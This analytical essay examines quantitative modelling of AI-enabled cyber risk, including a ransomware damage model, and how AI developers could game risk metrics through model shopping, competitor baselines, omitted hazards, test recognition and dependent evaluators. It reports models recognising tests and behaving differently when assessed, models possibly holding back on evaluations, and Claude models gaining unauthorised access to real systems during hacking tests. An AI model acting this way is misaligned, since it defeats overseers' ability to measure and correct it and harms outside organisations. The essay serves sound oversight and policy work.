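### A quantitative model of ransomware

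Researchers led by SaferAI have tried to estimate the amount of harm from an AI model's test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks. In the one it describes most fully, criminal groups break into small and medium-sized companies through software exposed to the internet, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

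They start with a baseline in which the criminals get no useful help from AI. With $N$ for the number of groups, $A$ for attacks per group per year, $P$ for the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ for the damage from each success, the yearly harm is:

$$N \times A \times P \times D = 10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}$$

The damage figure combines a 30% chance that the victim pays an average ransom of \$550,000 with \$650,000 in recovery costs. For the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps and estimated each one on the condition that the step before it had worked. They gave a best guess and a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten:

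| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt data and disable backups | 60% | 80% | 90% |

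The best guesses multiply to 6.4%, the low figures to about 0.1% and the high figures to 43%. All nine estimates would rarely be wrong in the same direction by chance, but they could be if the researchers misjudged how well small companies defend themselves.

Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice bad inputs by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer who spots altered figures may still accept a wrong one that looks normal.

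#### From test scores to damage

The researchers next used two sets of tests to estimate how much AI would change each factor. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each set, and asked experts what a factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably do.

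Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached made these estimates for the ransomware scenario. Ten factors and five tasks meant that each expert had to supply 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so long that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. They also ran the ransomware scenario this way to compare the model's estimates with those of the human experts.

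A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates in 100,000 draws, each using the ranges of one expert picked at random. These are the results for yearly damage from the imaginary experts:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | \$8.8 million | \$103 million | \$1.75 billion |
| A model that can do every task in both sets | \$30 million | \$196 million | \$2.9 billion |

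The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range covers only uncertainty about average yearly damage, not variation from year to year. The \$103 million and the baseline of \$102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the later figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

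The human experts expected much more harm than the AI's imaginary experts. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the imaginary experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans predicted an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the one the imaginary experts predicted. In the imaginary experts' estimates, the most likely damage only about doubled between the models of October 2025 and a model that could do every task. The predicted damage could therefore depend more on who makes the estimates than on a large improvement in AI.

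#### When narrow ranges lower the risk

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI *reduced* the calculated harm. The imaginary experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also traced the result to the ranges the AI gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

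False precision can make a risk look smaller as well as better understood. An overconfident expert who sets the highest value too low lowers the average, even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose average is one sixth of the sum of the lowest value, four times the best guess, and the highest value. If the lowest value is \$0.5 million, the best guess \$1 million and the highest value \$10 million, the average is \$2.4 million. If the expert cuts the highest value to \$2 million, the average drops to \$1.1 million.

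#### Dependence and missing paths

The calculation treats some factors as independent when they probably aren't. Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals should attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but their model doesn't include this link. Suppose it is equally likely that five groups try and each has a 2% chance of success, or that 15 groups try and each has a 10.8% chance. The averages are still ten groups and 6.4%, but the expected harm is about a third higher than you would get by multiplying those averages.

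The estimates share a more serious dependence on the test scores. If a test understates what an AI model can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model held back, every estimate based on it will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it.

Any route to harm that the researchers didn't model counts as zero, as in a nuclear risk assessment. They also didn't model new defences, which would lower the harm, and they assumed that criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards. They warn that their method probably underestimates rare, enormous losses.

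Adding up the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk from cybercrime, let alone from AI. The researchers had to keep each scenario narrow enough for experts to estimate, and they say that a "total risk" number to compare with a limit would be ideal but isn't yet possible. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### The case for calculating anyway

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who also mostly work at SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers should still build risk models. They point out that a dangerous capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. A test score is therefore only one input to a risk calculation, and a regulator who wants to weigh risks against benefits needs the result, expressed in units of harm and likelihood. An estimate made without scenarios may miss whole routes to harm, and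 people also need estimates to decide between scenarios.

A review of five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, found that each combined probabilities with fixed requirements for events it considered unacceptable. The review recommends the same approach for AI, with developers modelling the risks, independent experts auditing that work and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance. But it is hard to guarantee that an AI system meets fixed requirements, because nobody designs a trained model's internal workings part by part, so the review also calls for research into systems that could be proven safe.

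Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, somebody has to review the model. This works only for large effects. In the surveys behind their ransomware figures, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another, so a doubling of damage due to AI could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

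### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts before anyone assigns a probability, when analysts list the possible disasters. When a company tests a new drug, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to count cases. With the most advanced AI, some of the possible disasters have never happened and nobody has imagined them. An analyst can't give a probability to an event that isn't on the list, and people tend to list events similar to past ones.

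Murray and colleagues accept part of this. They chose scenarios partly because similar attacks were already common, and say entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would repeat this regularly, so that people imagine such events before they occur. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

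The details are meant to curb pessimism as well as complacency. An underwriter pricing a specific chain of events may find several steps implausible, which is harder to notice in a general warning about AI.

But the total would depend heavily on which disasters the writers thought of. If they added one that would cost \$500 billion, and the underwriters gave it a yearly chance of one in 1,000, expected losses would rise by \$500 million a year even though AI had become no more dangerous. That increase would be nearly five times the baseline for the ransomware scenario. Nobody would know how many such disasters the writers had missed, so a low total could mean that the risk was low or that the list was far from complete.

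## Which forms of gaming would carry over to AI

People who expect an AI risk metric to go the way of value-at-risk or the carbon baseline are arguing by analogy. Their argument has four premises:

1. The number will have consequences for the developer.
2. The developer will calculate the number or influence whoever does.
3. Moving the number will cost less than reducing the risk.
4. Outcomes will seldom show that the number was wrong.

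In other fields where these conditions held, the numbers were often wrong in the firm's favour, and in banking and some carbon projects there is good evidence that gaming was part of the reason. An AI metric that meets the same conditions will therefore probably be wrong in the same direction.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

AI risk numbers already have some consequences. Crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards, and California can fine developers that break their own policies. But developers also write the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges Anthropic to reverse an earlier retreat from its commitments to pause. Developers may have good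 reasons for such changes, but a firm that can change its thresholds has less need to game its risk estimates. Banks can't rewrite the Basel rules when their value-at-risk is too high. The analogy with banking will get stronger if laws start to set the thresholds.

AI developers calculate most of the numbers that matter. However, anyone can test a released model through its public interface, which nobody outside a bank can do with its trading book. This weakens the comparison with banking for released models, but not for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders also usually get the model with its safeguards on, whereas developers normally turn them off when testing how well the model can hack.

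Changing a test score can take very little effort. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts. It scores 10% if the developer allows one attempt per task, and 65% if the developer allows ten independent attempts. Making the model safer could mean months of delay. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious.

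On the other hand, AI developers want their models to look capable. A company that advertises its model as the best programmer on the market would have trouble explaining a poor score on a hacking test, since the skills overlap. Banks have no similar reason to report high risk. But the wish to look capable doesn't discourage gaming on tests of a model's safeguards or its willingness to misbehave, because a reassuring result on those tests is also good advertising.

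The premise about outcomes is weakest for harms that happen often, such as fraud, because these leave a record that people can compare with the estimates. Public use also provides some evidence about worse harms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from one Claude model's misbehaviour was very low. It said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a model had a 1% chance per month of contributing to one, six months without one would still be 94% likely, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

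So the argument is strongest for rare harms, unreleased models and tests where a reassuring score has no commercial cost. How far each form of gaming has gone varies a lot:

| Form of gaming | AI counterpart | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model shopping | Testing many versions and reporting one | Observed on a public leaderboard; only possible for tests of dangerous abilities |
| Inflated baseline | Comparing a model with a competitor's less protected one | Clauses that allow it observed; misuse of them only possible |
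| Omitted hazards | Leaving out internal use, combined systems or unlisted scenarios | Omissions observed; intent only possible |
| Known tests | Training on test material, or a model that recognises the test | Test recognition observed; deliberate use of it only possible |
| Dependent checkers | Evaluators who need the developer's permission | Dependence observed; a biased verdict only possible |

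### The best of 27 versions

The clearest case of model shopping in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that tested any.

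To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be luck, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that picks the highest score benefits from that luck. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high on average. Sellers of mortgage-backed securities benefited in the same way when they picked the most generous of several honest ratings.

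Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Private testing also has a legitimate use, because developers have to choose between candidate versions, and the one with the best score may really be slightly better. The researchers would still allow some private testing, but they want the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

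Developers benefit from high scores on a leaderboard but from low scores on a test with a danger threshold. A developer who wanted to stay under a threshold could report the weakest of several versions, write poor prompts or allow few attempts. The Arena study shows that companies used a generous testing rule when they stood to gain from a better score, but it doesn't show that any company has used these methods to lower a danger score.

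### Riskier competitors as a baseline

A developer can make the risk its model adds look small by choosing what to compare it with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

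The wording varied a good deal. Meta treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI promised that if it lowered its safeguards in response to a competitor, it would say so publicly and remain more protective than that competitor. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

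The reasoning behind such clauses is sensible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and argues that releasing one adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it concedes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such a baseline. A comparison made at release also can't show how much harm the model might do later.

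A moving baseline can let the total risk grow without limit. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, then after ten releases the riskiest model could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, even though every release met the rule. Williams and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual erosion, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can make intolerable risks seem normal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an alternative in which developers compare risks with a standard from a fixed date. That stops the baseline from moving, but a company could then have to prevent its model from giving help that competitors already provide freely.

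This baseline is easier to check than a carbon baseline in one respect, because the competitor's model exists and people can test it. But developers can't see all of a competitor's safeguards, and public claims about the model's abilities may be exaggerated. Each developer also has a reason to overestimate how dangerous the other's model is and underestimate how well protected it is.

Williams and colleagues point out that some risks also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw may harm additional people, even though it adds no new ability. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

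### What AI risk assessments leave out

#### Internal use

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

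Anthropic's August report covers internal use, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The complaint is therefore about what developers must do about internal use, not about a lack of assessments.

#### Combined systems

Two models can each fall below a risk threshold even when the risk from using them together is above it. Suppose an attack needs two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes the attack 9% of the time, but someone who uses each for its better step succeeds 81% of the time. If the models came from different companies, each company could truthfully report that its model was below a threshold of 50%.

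#### Unlisted scenarios

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Anthropic found one such scenario in its own testing. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anyone who counted only the risks of a model's normal use would have missed these incidents, because the safety tests themselves caused them.

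None of these omissions shows an intention to lower a number, any more than the narrow scope of most nuclear assessments did.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer can raise a score by training the model on the test questions, a problem called benchmark contamination. If a model could answer half of a 100-question test unaided, and its training data includes the answers to a random 20 of the questions, it will score about 60%. This can happen by accident, since developers collect training data from much of the internet.

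Training on material similar to a test can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues added Chatbot Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The researchers ran this experiment themselves, so it doesn't show whether companies have done the same.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to stay below a danger threshold. It is a bigger problem in tests of good behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game such tests.

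Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In its March review, METR thought this might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

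Better scores are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than an earlier one. The improvement could have come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Nobody would then have gamed the number, though the developer would still benefit from the result and have little reason to investigate.

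### Who controls the evaluators' access

Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for information, and sometimes for permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of one part of the August report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR says that it changed no conclusions in response to the company.

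Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR has criticised Anthropic in other reviews too. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an earlier report's section on automated research, covering risks up to February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has clearly behaved differently from the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by polluters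 and mostly told the regulator that the plants were within the limits.

However, METR has broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe is low, which is the conclusion that matters most. A developer has little reason to suppress a review that criticises its reasoning but accepts its conclusion. External review will face a harder test when an evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

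Gyges (2026) says flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, METR is short of staff, and some of its employees have close friends at AI companies. METR has disclosed these social ties and that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show that METR has softened a finding.

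Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and office space, but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

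Anthropic used its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the redacted evidence, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

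For AI evaluators, money may matter less than access to models. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about \$71 million in commitments in six months. If that money comes from donors rather than developers, no single company can cut off METR's funding, though a developer can still deny it access to its models.

### Easier to retest, harder to keep up with

AI models are much easier to test repeatedly than reactors. An evaluator can run the same model on thousands of tasks in a few days, and several laboratories can test identical copies. Nobody can rerun a reactor accident to see how often it would damage the core. Repeated testing reduces the effect of luck on the results and makes it harder for a developer to rely on one favourable result.

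But repetition doesn't correct an error that every test shares. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running 10,000 tests would reduce the margin of error to about 0.2 percentage points, but the estimate would still be a fifth of the real rate.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its two reviews on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months later. Bank supervisors need a year or more of losses to catch a moderately bad risk model, and a developer may replace an AI model before anyone has collected that much evidence. New tools can also make an old model more dangerous, so even an accurate score can go out of date.

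Unlike a reactor, an AI model might behave differently when it is being assessed. Regulators have dealt before with firms that change their behaviour in response to a test, but if the model itself does this, replacing a dishonest manager or a friendly auditor won't solve the problem.

### Six rules for an AI metric

The record in other fields supports six rules, though some have much better evidence behind them than others:

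| Rule | Supporting case | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent calculation | The pollution audits in Gujarat | Strong: a randomised trial, though it changed several things together and concerned pollution |
| Fixed methods with logged changes | Banks' choice of risk models, including JPMorgan's replacement | Moderate: clear patterns, but less certain motives |
| Unannounced tests | Volkswagen and quarter-end borrowing | Moderate: firms exploited known tests, but AI models may recognise surprise ones |
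| Later checks against incidents | Backtesting of value-at-risk | Moderate for frequent harms, weak for rare ones |
| Several measures | The output floor and JPMorgan's other risk limits | Weak: sound reasoning, but JPMorgan ignored its other warnings |
| Ranges instead of single estimates | The Reactor Safety Study and the Space Shuttle | Weak: single figures misled people, but there is little evidence that ranges improve decisions |

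#### Independent calculation

A regulator could copy the Gujarat arrangements by assigning evaluators to developers, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeat checks are more practical for AI than for carbon baselines because the second team can test the same model.

The main drawback of adding evaluators is that each one gains access to valuable secrets and could leak a model or a training method. Few people also have the skills for the work. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Publishing more would make it easier to spot evaluators who favor developers, but it would also reveal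 more of the developers' secrets.

#### Fixed methods with logged changes

Before testing, a developer would state which version of the model it will test, how many attempts it will allow and how much effort it will put into the prompts. It would then publish every result. This would prevent it from choosing the best of 27 versions after seeing the scores.

The log should also cover the thresholds and promises attached to the metric. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count. About 75% of the changes Zhu traced either weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments out of their accounts, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

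A Claude AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. California already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list each one. Zhu proposes such a list. A marked-up copy of the old text also works. In the one revision with such a copy that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two.

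A log is easy to keep, but a fixed method can quickly become useless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models had become too good for the scores to distinguish between them. A regulator therefore has to allow new tests. It could require developers to run the old and new tests side by side for a while, as long as the old ones still measure something.

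#### Unannounced tests

Evaluators could draw questions from a secret pool and test the version that customers are using, on dates the developer doesn't know. The regulator could still use a fixed method by publishing the procedure and keeping only the questions secret. The American dispute over bank stress tests shows the drawback of secrecy, which is that outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes. The regulator would also have to keep writing new questions, because each use risks revealing the old ones.

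Running a test unannounced won't help if the model recognises its artificial style. Evaluators could instead examine how models handle real work, much as researchers detected Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving its cars on ordinary roads. That would mean reading people's conversations and files, which would intrude on their privacy.

#### Later checks against incidents

Developers would record their risk estimates and compare them with what happened. That comparison requires a thorough search for incidents, as Anthropic's search for unauthorised access shows. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. The company found a fourth only after it discovered, while preparing files for METR, that the search had missed some records. It then scanned about 481 million records. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed.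 The search found no other case of similar severity.

So the need to show records to an outsider helped correct the developer's own count. Such checks take a huge amount of storage and computing. In this case, the developer also relied on its own model to look for its models' misconduct. Incidents can also lead developers to correct old ratings. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic revised a past assessment of chemical and biological risks after finding a gap in a safety filter that had lasted eleven months.

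This rule comes too late for catastrophes. Near misses can help, as they do with reactors, but people have to agree on how close each one came to disaster.

#### Several measures

The output floor stops a bank from using its own model to reduce its capital requirement below a set level. An AI regulator could similarly require minimum safeguards for any model trained with a very large amount of compute, whatever its test scores. Developers would then gain less from gaming the tests, but those with large, harmless models would have to pay for safeguards they didn't need.

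If a model recognised all of its behavioural tests as tests, they would offer less protection than one might expect from their number. It would be better to combine measures that can fail for different reasons, such as compute, test scores and incident records. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when these measures conflict, or a developer will cite whichever looks best.

#### Ranges instead of single estimates

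In the earlier example, a developer could report that the model completes the dangerous task 10% of the time with one attempt and 65% of the time with ten. A regulator would learn far more from both numbers than from either alone, and producing both takes only some extra computing. Giving an honest range for the yearly harm is harder, because most of the uncertainty comes from how criminals and defenders will behave.

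A wide range may also leave a regulator unable to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, as when the threshold is 50% and the range runs from 10% to 65%. A regulator who acts on the top of the range will hold back some safe models. As with reactors, the regulator would have to stop developers from claiming too narrow a range, for example by requiring ten attempts at every task.
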